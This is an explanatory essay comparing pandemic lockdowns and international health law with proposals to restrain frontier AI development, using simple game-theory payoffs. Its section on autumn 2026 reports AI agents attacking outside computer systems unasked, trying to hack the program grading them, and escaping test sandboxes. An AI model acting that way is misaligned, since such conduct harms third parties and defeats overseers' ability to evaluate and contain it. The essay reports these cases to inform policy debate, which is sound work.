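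Suppose a country that restrains AI also loses 3, in delayed medicines and lost income. If its rival races, it loses a further 4 by falling behind. Restraint averts a harm of 10 only if both countries hold back, because a dangerous system built in either country endangers both. If both race, each gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, but a country that holds back alone gets −3 − 4 = −7. A country gained by locking down whatever its neighbour did, but a country that restrains AI alone ends up worse off than if it had raced too.

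Whether an agreement would hold depends on what a country gains by racing past a rival that has slowed down. If that is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 7, neither country wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and are tempted to settle for a hare. Assurance is enough to sustain such an agreement, but it has to be strong. If a country thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 7*p* − 7(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 4*p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above 0.7. Verification is valuable because it can raise a government's confidence from 50% to 80%.

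If racing past a restrained rival is worth 9, the country would rather cheat than keep its word, even if it is certain the other side will comply. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, so somebody has to enforce the agreement by imposing a penalty of more than 2 on whoever breaks it.

If a country that races also does harm worth 8 to itself, for instance because it loses control of its own systems, its payoff from racing past a restrained rival falls from 9 to 1. If both race, each gets −8. A country that restrains itself while its rival races still gets −7, which is bad but better than −8. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, just as a lockdown was.

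| Situation | Both restrain | Restrains alone | Holds out while the other restrains | Neither restrains | What mutual restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Nothing |
| AI, racing past a restrained rival gains 4 | 7 | −7 | 4 | 0 | Assurance |
| AI, racing past a restrained rival gains 9 | 7 | −7 | 9 | 0 | Enforcement |
| AI, gains 9, but racing costs the racer 8 | 7 | −7 | 1 | −8 | Nothing |

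If that self-inflicted harm is above 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and if it is above 7, restraint is worthwhile even if the other side shows none. People who disagree about international limits on AI often seem to disagree about which row of this table describes the real world. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to escape its makers' control would choose a row near the bottom, while someone who thinks the main danger is that the other side gets a decisive weapon first would choose the row above it.

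Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that people too readily assume a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligent AI first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is going to rush, the country has a good reason to rush too, because it would lower the risk and also win. But if the risk is only 10% when neither rushes, a country that rushes while its competitor holds back raises the risk of extinction, including for its own people, from 10% to 50%.

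On those numbers, rushing gives a country a 50% chance of a world order that it leads, and restraint gives it a 90% chance of a compromise between its own preferred order and its competitor's. If extinction counts as zero, rushing is the better choice only for a government that values the compromise less than five-ninths as much as the order it would lead. A government that fears its rival could feel that way, but the condition is demanding, so the danger itself can partly replace an enforcer.

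Carlsmith argues that in a stag hunt, a government that announces that its opponents will obviously cheat gives them a reason to do so. If mutual restraint is possible, credible signs of willingness make it more likely. But Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is a stag hunt, and describes a worse possibility that neither game captures. A government that does not believe in the risk will rush ahead whatever others do, and would not want an agreement even if everyone else kept to it.

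### What the companies did in the autumn of 2026

The clearest evidence so far of how AI rivals behave comes from companies, which in the second half of 2026 began to slow down, or at least to say they should.

Staff of the leading laboratories had already described this problem in a July statement with 1,386 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The −7 in the table represents this fear of holding back alone.

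In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

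The plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting, and thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

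The response was quicker than anything in March 2020. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

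This looks much like the imitation that Sebhatu and colleagues found among governments. The companies were similarly unsure what would work and had the same reason not to be the last to respond. Amodei's theory of how this happens is the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, the other companies usually became much more interested in the practice. The same mechanism may not spread a slowdown, because a company that copies a slowdown may fall behind, whereas it gives up little by copying a safety practice.

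Several powerful people publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had argued against slowing down two days before the essay came out, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. He did so again on 15 September, while Amodei was repeating the call at a conference in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Huang's advice as "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells chips to the competing laboratories, so a promise that they will all slow down together gives it no reason to agree. The nearest equivalents in a pandemic were the businesses that lockdowns closed, but governments didn't need their consent.

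Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that unregulated competition is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but did not see why a company in that position should set the pace. Although this objection does not show that a slowdown would be wrong, it suggests that rivals will read such a proposal as an attempt to preserve the current ranking, and that companies further behind will want something in return.

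OpenAI had meanwhile stopped some of its training without waiting for an agreement. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers test a system, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety. It paused again in September after its agents escaped from a sandbox despite improved security, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), gives the dates of the second pause as 20 September to 1 October.

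These pauses fit the bottom row of the table better than any other. OpenAI had reason to fear what its own systems would do next, both to itself and to others, and like a government locking down, it paused even though its competitors had not promised to do the same. But a pause of less than two weeks barely sets a company back, so these cases do not show what OpenAI would do if safety required a year-long pause.

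Anthropic followed on 30 November. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors did not think the company had given up much, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

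Lifland reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. The group suspected that its model understated the effect a little. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

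Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligent AI. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are so short because researchers carry on with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock pointed out that this falls well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

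The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the lower speed in his analogy from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

We therefore learned less about the payoffs from the autumn's events than the headlines suggested. Companies that compete fiercely can copy one another's caution within hours, and one of them will pause briefly on its own when it finds its own systems alarming. But every step they took was small compared with a lockdown, which closed whole industries for weeks. Small steps are consistent with every row of the table, including the one in which nobody will make a large sacrifice without enforcement.

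### Should states restrain AI, and could they?

Governments have more power than companies to enforce restraint, but so far they have used little of it. On 29 September the leaders of the big technology companies met President Trump at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. However, the United States and China took a small joint step that month towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

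The case for going further starts with the time that safety work needs. If each generation of AI systems arrives before researchers know how to control it, they will eventually face one they can't control. Carlsmith thinks that opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Anyone who accepts that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, but still rules out slowing down, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. Carlsmith's main demand is that states now build the means to slow AI development, so that they can use them if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This is less than the immediate pause that Lifland wants, and a government could agree to it without deciding how large the risk is.

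Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about restraint within a single country. States exist partly to solve coordination problems between private parties, and they already require detailed safety evidence for nuclear power stations and airliners. A government can also act fast. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh. Domestic rules would remove much of the pressure that the companies' staff complained about, because all the labs in the country would have to slow down together.

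A country that slows down AI development alone would still face pressure from abroad. It can use its head start to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until the lead runs out. Or it can drop out of the race, which leaves the others to create the danger. New Zealand, by contrast, kept the virus out for long periods with strict rules at home and a closed border, whatever other countries did.

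For this reason Amodei also wants an international agreement, and he ranks the possible ones by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. One requiring rival powers to test their models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. ABC News reported that Amodei compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. The argument is that a country slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little of its strategic advantage.

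A modest speed limit is easier to agree to because each country gives up less by slowing down and loses less if it is the only one to comply. However, it probably also averts less than the full harm of 10 in the example, since a slightly slower race can still end badly. Locking down early involved less of a trade-off because it could also shorten the lockdown.

Carlsmith favours restraint by states but acknowledges several serious arguments against it. An international limit needs someone with the power to stop everyone else, which concentrates control over AI in very few hands. A badly designed limit could give authoritarian governments the lead. Restraint that proves unnecessary or is carried out clumsily could cause a backlash and make the next attempt harder. Progress that builds up during a pause might also arrive all at once when the pause ends, before society has had a chance to adapt.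 Carlsmith accepts that these drawbacks could at some point outweigh the benefits of restraint even while a real danger remains.

Delaying AI also harms people who need cures it could bring sooner. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Lockdowns imposed losses too, but people could see within weeks whether hospitals were coping and press for an end. If AI restraint works, voters may notice that medicines came late but not that a disaster was prevented.

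The table has no row for the government Carlsmith describes that does not believe in the risk. That government would replace the 10 with zero and count only the costs, so even perfect mutual restraint would be worth −3 to it. More assurance would not change its mind, and other countries could bring it in only by paying or threatening it. In March 2020, governments that doubted the danger could look at Italian hospitals, and few doubted it for long. Amodei similarly asked the AI companies to treat the Hugging Face attack as if it had happened to them. OpenAI, to which it had happened, paused twice, but the White House saw the same events and asked the companies to press ahead.

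## What did international law require, and who could enforce it?

Governments needed no treaty to lock down, but the International Health Regulations (IHR) set binding rules for reporting outbreaks and restricting travel and trade. A government may gain by breaking these rules even when doing so harms other countries, so the IHR are a good test of what a binding agreement achieves when nobody can punish a breach.

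### What states had promised

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) were in force in 2020 and applied to 196 states. Once WHO's assembly had adopted the rules, they applied without ratification to every member that did not reject them within 18 months. The table lists the main duties and the strongest response open to WHO or other states when a government ignored one.

| Subject | What a state had to do | Possible response to a breach |
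|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 6) | Tell WHO of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it | WHO can use reports from other sources |
| Verification (Article 10) | Answer WHO's questions about a suspected event within 24 hours | WHO can share what it knows with other states |
| Temporary recommendations (Article 15) | Nothing, because they are advice | None |
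| Measures stricter than WHO advises (Article 43) | Justify major disruptions to travel or trade within 48 hours, and review the measures within three months | WHO can ask the state to reconsider |
| Disputes (Article 56) | Try to settle them peacefully | Arbitration, if both states have accepted it |

No article provides for a fine, a loss of voting rights or any other penalty. States report to WHO's assembly on how they have carried out the rules, and the assembly periodically reviews how the rules are working.

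The deadlines also allow more time than they appear to. The 24 hours for notification begin only once the state has assessed the event. It must consider whether the event's impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify. National officials should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, so a government has about three days after the news reaches the capital. Local health workers should pass such news upwards "immediately", but the IHR don't set a number of hours for that.

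After the first notice, a state must keep giving WHO timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including on what affects the spread of the disease. If Chinese officials held back evidence in January 2020 that people were infecting each other, they broke this duty, whether or not they had met the 24-hour deadline. The deadline for answering WHO's questions is also hard to apply to Wuhan. Chinese officials briefed WHO two days after its first request, which looks late, but on the same day that WHO formally requested verification.

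WHO may follow up press reports and other unofficial sources, as it did with Wuhan, but it must try to verify them with the government concerned before acting on them. It must also withhold most of what a government reports to it from general release to other states until there is a reason such as an international health emergency or confirmed spread across borders. This confidentiality protects a country that reports early from an immediate travel ban, but it leaves other countries uninformed for longer.

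If a government refuses WHO's offer of help, WHO can tell other states what it knows, provided the risk is large enough. The director-general can also declare an emergency over the government's objections. Welsh points out that how these powers are used depends heavily on who is director-general. They let WHO inform other states and embarrass the government, but a government that has decided to accept some embarrassment can ignore them.

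### Article 43 and the closed borders

Article 43 lets a state go further than WHO advises if the measure protects health at least as well as WHO's recommendations would and restricts traffic no more than any reasonably available alternative that would give adequate protection. The state must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific advice from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on whatever information there is. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its reasons.

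Governments disregarded WHO's advice against travel restrictions. A handful imposed them on China in January 2020, and dozens more followed after the emergency declaration. In February at least two-thirds of the countries with restrictions had not reported them to WHO. China closed its own borders to most foreigners on 28 March, and all 194 WHO members eventually adopted some cross-border measure.

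Some governments may not have understood the rule. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO asked governments to justify their extra restrictions. Some replied that the measures were not "health-related" and wrongly concluded that the IHR did not cover them (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020, *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks*).

The IHR Review Committee, the expert panel that advises WHO on how the regulations are working, reported on the pandemic in May 2021. It found that most of the rules were sound and put much of the blame on states that had not carried them out, especially the rules on preparedness. It wanted stronger accountability but proposed no sanctions. Its main idea was a regular review in which governments would examine one another's preparedness and compliance. On travel, the committee said that WHO's role and the incentives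 for states to comply needed further study.

Whether the bans were illegal is still disputed. In February 2020, sixteen specialists in global health law argued in *The Lancet* that many of them were. On their reading of Article 43, a government needs scientific grounds to restrict travel and cannot do so purely as a precaution. They argued that neither the research nor WHO supported these restrictions, and that even if the bans worked, governments had less disruptive options, such as screening travellers and monitoring contacts. They also argued that some measures fed racism against people of Asian descent, although the IHR require full respect for human rights. Their reading of Article 43 predated the pandemic. Fourteen scholars had worked on the article's meaning at a conference in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in April 2019.

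*Justified Border Closures do not violate the International Health Regulations 2005*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, took the opposing view. It argued that international law lets governments do their best to protect their people if they observe certain conditions, and that the *Lancet* piece had overlooked limits on the reach of the IHR. Article 43 gives this view some support because it allows for decisions made before the evidence is sufficient, and in January 2020 the evidence about this virus was plainly insufficient.

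In *Border Closures*, a 2020 chapter in the book *Vulnerable*, Steven Hoffman (one of the sixteen) and Patrick Fafard treat bans on travellers from particular countries as clearly illegal. But at least 113 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France and Germany, had closed their borders to almost everyone, and Hoffman and Fafard call those closures "possibly legal but probably illegal". Total closures were more disruptive than targeted bans but easier to defend in law, because earlier research had covered only targeted bans and a government could say that nobody knew whether a total closure would work.

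By 2022, thirteen of the original sixteen had moved towards the governments' position, accepting that a travel restriction could be lawful if it followed the evolving evidence and no less restrictive alternative was feasible. That year Forman and Habibi, in *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19*, noted that interpretations still varied widely and proposed judging each measure by whether it was necessary and proportionate. The failure to report is a much clearer breach, because identifying it doesn't require judging the science.

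No court or arbitrator has settled the question. Article 56 of the International Health Regulations tells states in a dispute to negotiate or find a mediator. If both agree, they can then refer the dispute to the WHO director-general. Villarreal (2022) describes arbitration as the last step, binding only on states that have accepted it. In a 2020 essay for the Middle Temple, a London association of barristers, Beltrami wrote that no state had ever used the procedure. By April 2020, almost any government that brought a case over another country's travel ban would have had to defend its own.

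### Was WHO's advice right?

WHO based its case against travel bans on studies of earlier outbreaks, mainly of influenza and Ebola. Those studies had generally found that restrictions delayed an epidemic slightly but did not prevent it, and that they also held up supplies and health workers.

Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) partly agreed in the first major study of COVID-19, published in *Science*. They modelled infections within populations and the movement of infected people between them, by air and on the ground. They estimated that sealing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, since many infected people had already left, but reduced the number of cases exported to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. Even a lasting 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would have changed the course of the epidemic only modestly, unless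 people also reduced transmission within communities by half or more.

A travel ban that stops most infected travellers achieves little by itself. Suppose the number of infected people trying to enter a country doubles every five days. A ban that stops 80% of them cuts arrivals to one-fifth, but arrivals return to their earlier level after about 2.3 doublings, or 12 days. With a ban that stops 90%, this takes about 17 days. The delay helps only if a government uses it to prepare, and most governments did not use February 2020 to do so.

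Later research supported the early effect, but the evidence was weak. In *BMJ Global Health*, Grépin and colleagues (2021) reviewed 29 studies, which broadly agreed that the Wuhan measures had cut exported cases by 70% to 80% and that acting early mattered. But most were modelling studies, and most of those on international restrictions did not account for domestic measures taken at the same time, which probably biased the results.

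Russell and colleagues (2021), in *The Lancet Public Health*, estimated that with normal travel in May 2020, visitors would have contributed more than 10% of new infections in about three-quarters of the 136 countries they examined. By September, they would have contributed no more than 10% in about two-thirds of 162 countries. Closing a border therefore helped most where there was little infection at home, as in New Zealand. A country with a large epidemic of its own gained little by keeping foreigners out, and Britain's ban on flights from southern Africa did not stop Omicron.

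WHO's blanket advice against travel restrictions was wrong for some countries at some times, and WHO gradually moved away from it. In late February it conceded that restrictions might have limited value in some circumstances, and by the end of April it was recommending "appropriate" travel measures. Lee and Piper (2025) argue in *Latest revisions to the International Health Regulations will fail to prevent future travel chaos* that the 2024 amendments to the regulations did not resolve the problem.

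The power to punish states, which critics often say WHO lacked, could have done harm early in the pandemic. In February 2020, WHO might have fined states for ignoring its advice against travel restrictions, including some that went on to use border closures well. Penalties increase compliance whether or not a rule is right, so they can make a mistaken rule more harmful. Enforcement is safest for duties that remain sensible even when the science changes, such as telling WHO what measures a government has taken and why. Any limit on AI would raise the same problem, because researchers do not know exactly where the danger begins.

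### Would stronger penalties have helped?

Many proposals for reform after the pandemic called for sanctions on states that break their promises. Welsh thinks these proposals mostly misread the problem. Few international agreements contain punishments, and neither law nor state practice has made enforcement central to infectious disease control. States also share an interest in not demanding reparations from one another for breaking the rules, since any of them could be next at fault.

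The usual argument for sanctions is that early warning is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, so states are tempted to leave the work to others. Welsh sees a conflict over who pays and who benefits. Rich countries want fast information about outbreaks everywhere and will pay for that. Poor countries mainly want money for their own health systems, since they gain little from a warning if they have no laboratories or hospital beds to act on it. Rich countries can also do a good deal to protect themselves whatever happens elsewhere, so not all of them accept the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". In these circumstances, sanctions would fall hardest on states that lack the means to comply.

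This is convincing about surveillance and preparedness, which cost money that many governments do not have, but less so about January 2020. China had capable laboratories and did not need foreign aid to tell WHO what its doctors were seeing. More generous funding would not have removed another obstacle that Welsh accepts is real, uncertainty over whether others will break their promises. Welsh's example is the withholding of information about transmission.

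Few international agreements contain penalties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep agreements without the threat of penalties because the agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. More demanding agreements need stronger penalties, they argued, because states can gain more by cheating. If they are right, the shortage of penalties in existing treaties is weak evidence that a far more demanding treaty on AI could do without them.

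Compensation and penalties can also substitute for one another. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country *L*, that other countries pay it *C* in compensation, and that if it stays silent they will find out with probability *q* and impose a penalty *P*. On financial grounds alone, the country will report if *L* − *C* is smaller than *q* × *P*. With a loss like South Korea's $2.6 billion from MERS, no compensation and a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $5.2 billion, which no government would agree to in advance. With $2 billion in compensation, a penalty above $1.2 billion would be enough. The IHR provided neither compensation nor penalties and relied on governments' sense of duty, their reputations and the likelihood that the news would get out anyway.

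Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and from the early 1990s richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. It is one of the most successful environmental treaties, although the available substitutes made compliance easier. Frontier AI currently has no substitute that would give a country the same economic and military advantages.

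### What would enforce a halt to AI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement that would put much more pressure on states than the International Health Regulations do. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include nearly every country.

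The agreement's central rule would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and supervision, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover training on a scale that companies had already reached. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The parties could change the limit later.

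Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) could be kept together only in a monitored facility. These rules would apply to companies and laboratories as well as to states, and each government would have to enforce them under its own law.

Scher and colleagues would first try to attract reluctant countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, members could impose economic sanctions. If there were credible evidence that someone was about to build superintelligence, the draft text accompanying the paper would also let members use cyber sabotage, seize chips or, as a last resort, launch military strikes on the hardware, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues want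 these powers to cover non-members because others could catch up quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

The IHR had none of these sanctions, and WHO had no power to approve or forbid a measure before a government took it. The IHR also lacked a clear line between permitted and prohibited measures. Lawyers could argue for two years about whether a closed border was more restrictive than a "reasonably available" alternative, whereas inspectors who can see the chips could check whether a training run passed 10²⁴ operations. But a fixed limit that is safe when governments sign the agreement may be too high a few years later, because better algorithms make models trained with the same number of operations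 more capable every year.

Most states would have reason to dislike this bargain. The two countries furthest ahead would control the executive council, at least at first, and could punish others for trying to catch up. Welsh's question about who pays and who benefits applies here too. Offering other states access to AI infrastructure is an attempt to answer it, but a government that depends on foreign data centres may fear losing that access in an unrelated dispute. The provision for military force would be even harder to accept, because a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the evidence for the strike might be wrong.

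Smaller states might still join, because the United States and China together could put a great deal of pressure on them. The two countries could not coerce each other as easily. Sanctions would hurt both, and force would be extremely dangerous, so the most credible threat would be to resume racing. In the previous section's example where cheating is advantageous, a country gets 7 from mutual restraint and 9 from racing while its rival holds back. If the rival responds by racing too, both get 0 from then on. The cheater would gain 2 once and lose 7 in every later round, leaving it worse off if the game continues for many rounds.

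Many agreements between powerful states survive this way without an enforcer, but they depend on the victim being able to retaliate. A country that discovered an undeclared travel ban in 2020 could close its own border the next day. With AI, a country might discover a rival's secret project only after the rival had gained a decisive advantage or built a system that neither country could control. The threat to resume racing would work only if each side could detect cheating in time to respond.

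Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also list its downsides, which include giving up the American lead in AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and forgoing the benefits of more capable systems. They suggest reaching the agreement in stages, and want the text ready in case governments become alarmed enough to adopt it. The SARS epidemic alarmed governments and sped up negotiations on the IHR, but the rules they adopted in 2005 still had no penalties.

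## What did governments enforce at home, and did people comply?

Nearly all the enforceable rules in the pandemic came from national, state or city authorities acting under their own laws. WHO could not punish a government, but police in England could fine someone for visiting a friend's home. International limits on AI would also depend on domestic authorities. Even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves each government to enforce the rules on its own companies.

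### Fines in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales could send people home, break up gatherings and issue fixed penalty notices, which are fines that a person can pay to avoid prosecution. A first fine was £60 in March 2020. In England it rose to £200 that September, and fines doubled with each further offence, up to £6,400. Under national guidance, officers were to talk to people, explain the rules and encourage them to comply before fining anyone.

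*Policing the Pandemic in England and Wales* (McVie, Murray and colleagues, 2023) counted 122,506 fines for breaking the rules on movement and gatherings between 27 March 2020 and 31 May 2021. The fines went to 116,107 people, or about one adult in 400, and only 4.4% of them received more than one. Officers issued about two-thirds of the fines in the last five months. By then they were moving "more quickly to enforcement" when someone had clearly broken the law, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Fixed Penalty Notices (FPNs) issued under COVID-19 emergency health regulations* (2022).

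Many people fined for breaking COVID-19 rules in England and Wales did not pay. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Update on Coronavirus FPNs issued by forces in England and Wales* (2022) covers fines under all the rules up to February 2022. Recipients had paid 70,495 fines within the 28 days allowed, contested 2,755 and left 51,353 (about 41%) unpaid. The police thought this was normal for fines of this kind, such as those for motoring offences.

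Some of the fines were wrong. The authorities cancelled 5.2% of those that McVie and colleagues counted, and almost a quarter of those issued in the West Midlands. *The Government response to covid-19* (2021), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that 27% of the fines prosecutors reviewed in February 2021 were incorrect. The rate for all fines was probably lower, because prosecutors mostly saw fines that people had refused or failed to pay. But the rules had changed at least 65 times in little more than a year, and nine out of ten police officers in one survey said the rules were unclear. The committee wanted the authorities to review every fine.

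Fines this rare can't have frightened many people by themselves. If one adult in ten broke the rules once in those 14 months, there would have been about 4.7 million breaches. Each would have carried a 2.6% chance of a £200 fine, an expected cost of about £5. The law may still have affected behaviour by making clear what others expected. McVie and colleagues thought it difficult to assess how much enforcement affected compliance. A regulator of frontier AI would start with a much easier task, because it would have a few large companies to watch instead of 47 million adults.

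### Quarantine in New Zealand

New Zealand put much of its enforcement at the border. From April 2020, almost everyone who arrived had to spend 14 days in a managed isolation or quarantine facility (Jack and Corich, *Rapid Assessment of MIQ*). Most of these were hotels. The ministry that ran them, MBIE (2022), reported that almost 230,000 travellers had stayed in them and that the system had stopped more than 4,600 cases at the border, about one for every 50 travellers.

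Very few people escaped from New Zealand's hotel quarantine. *Investigation Of Recent Absconding Incident Will Continue To Strengthen MIQ System*, an official statement published by Scoop, reported 18 absconders among the first 180,000 people, or one in 10,000. Guards could watch a hotel door far more easily than police could watch every home in England, and travellers knew they could leave after two weeks. By the end of 2021, New Zealand had recorded about 50 deaths from COVID-19.

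This was hardest on citizens stuck abroad. There were never enough rooms, and from September 2021 the government allocated them through an online queue in random order. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the system had in some cases unjustifiably limited citizens' right to enter their own country.

### How China's lockdowns ended

China enforced its rules the most strictly and for the longest time. Local officials and neighbourhood committees sealed off apartment blocks, tested whole cities and took infected people to government quarantine centres, often along with their close contacts. In Shanghai, authorities confined most of the city's 25 million people to their homes for about two months in the spring of 2022, and many ran short of food.

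For a long time this worked. By early December 2022, mainland China had officially recorded just over 5,200 deaths in a population of 1.4 billion. But the Omicron variant spread so easily that cities had to lock down repeatedly. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Protests broke out in several cities. On 7 December the government let people with mild infections isolate at home and dropped most compulsory testing.

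China was badly prepared to end its zero-COVID policy. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. Official data were incomplete, so the estimate was based on obituaries at three universities and internet searches for funeral services. Its range is therefore wide, from 0.7 to 4.4 million.

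Strict enforcement gave China almost three years to prepare, but the government did not use that time to protect its oldest citizens, even though vaccines were available for two of those years. A pause in AI development could fail in the same way if governments focused on enforcing it and put too little effort into the safety research that would let them end it.

### Sweden's recommendations

Sweden relied mostly on voluntary guidance, with its public health agency urging people to work from home, avoid unnecessary travel and stay in if they had symptoms. Only a few rules were binding, such as the limits on gatherings and a ban on visits to care homes. In January 2021 parliament passed a temporary law that let the government restrict shops and other businesses.

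Swedes changed their behaviour substantially without orders, though less than they would have under a lockdown, according to Born, Dietrich and Müller's *The lockdown effect* (2021). They compared Sweden with a "synthetic" Sweden, a combination of European countries that had locked down, weighted so that its epidemic matched Sweden's before the lockdowns took effect. From the gap that opened up afterwards, they estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced infections in the first half of 2020 by about 75% and deaths by 38%. They thought it would have added little to the economic cost.

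By the end of 2020, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's. Sweden compares much better over 2020 to 2022 as a whole, when by most estimates it had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe. In February 2022, Sweden's Corona Commission concluded that relying on advice had been fundamentally right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully, including by closing some indoor venues in March 2020.

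### Why people stayed at home

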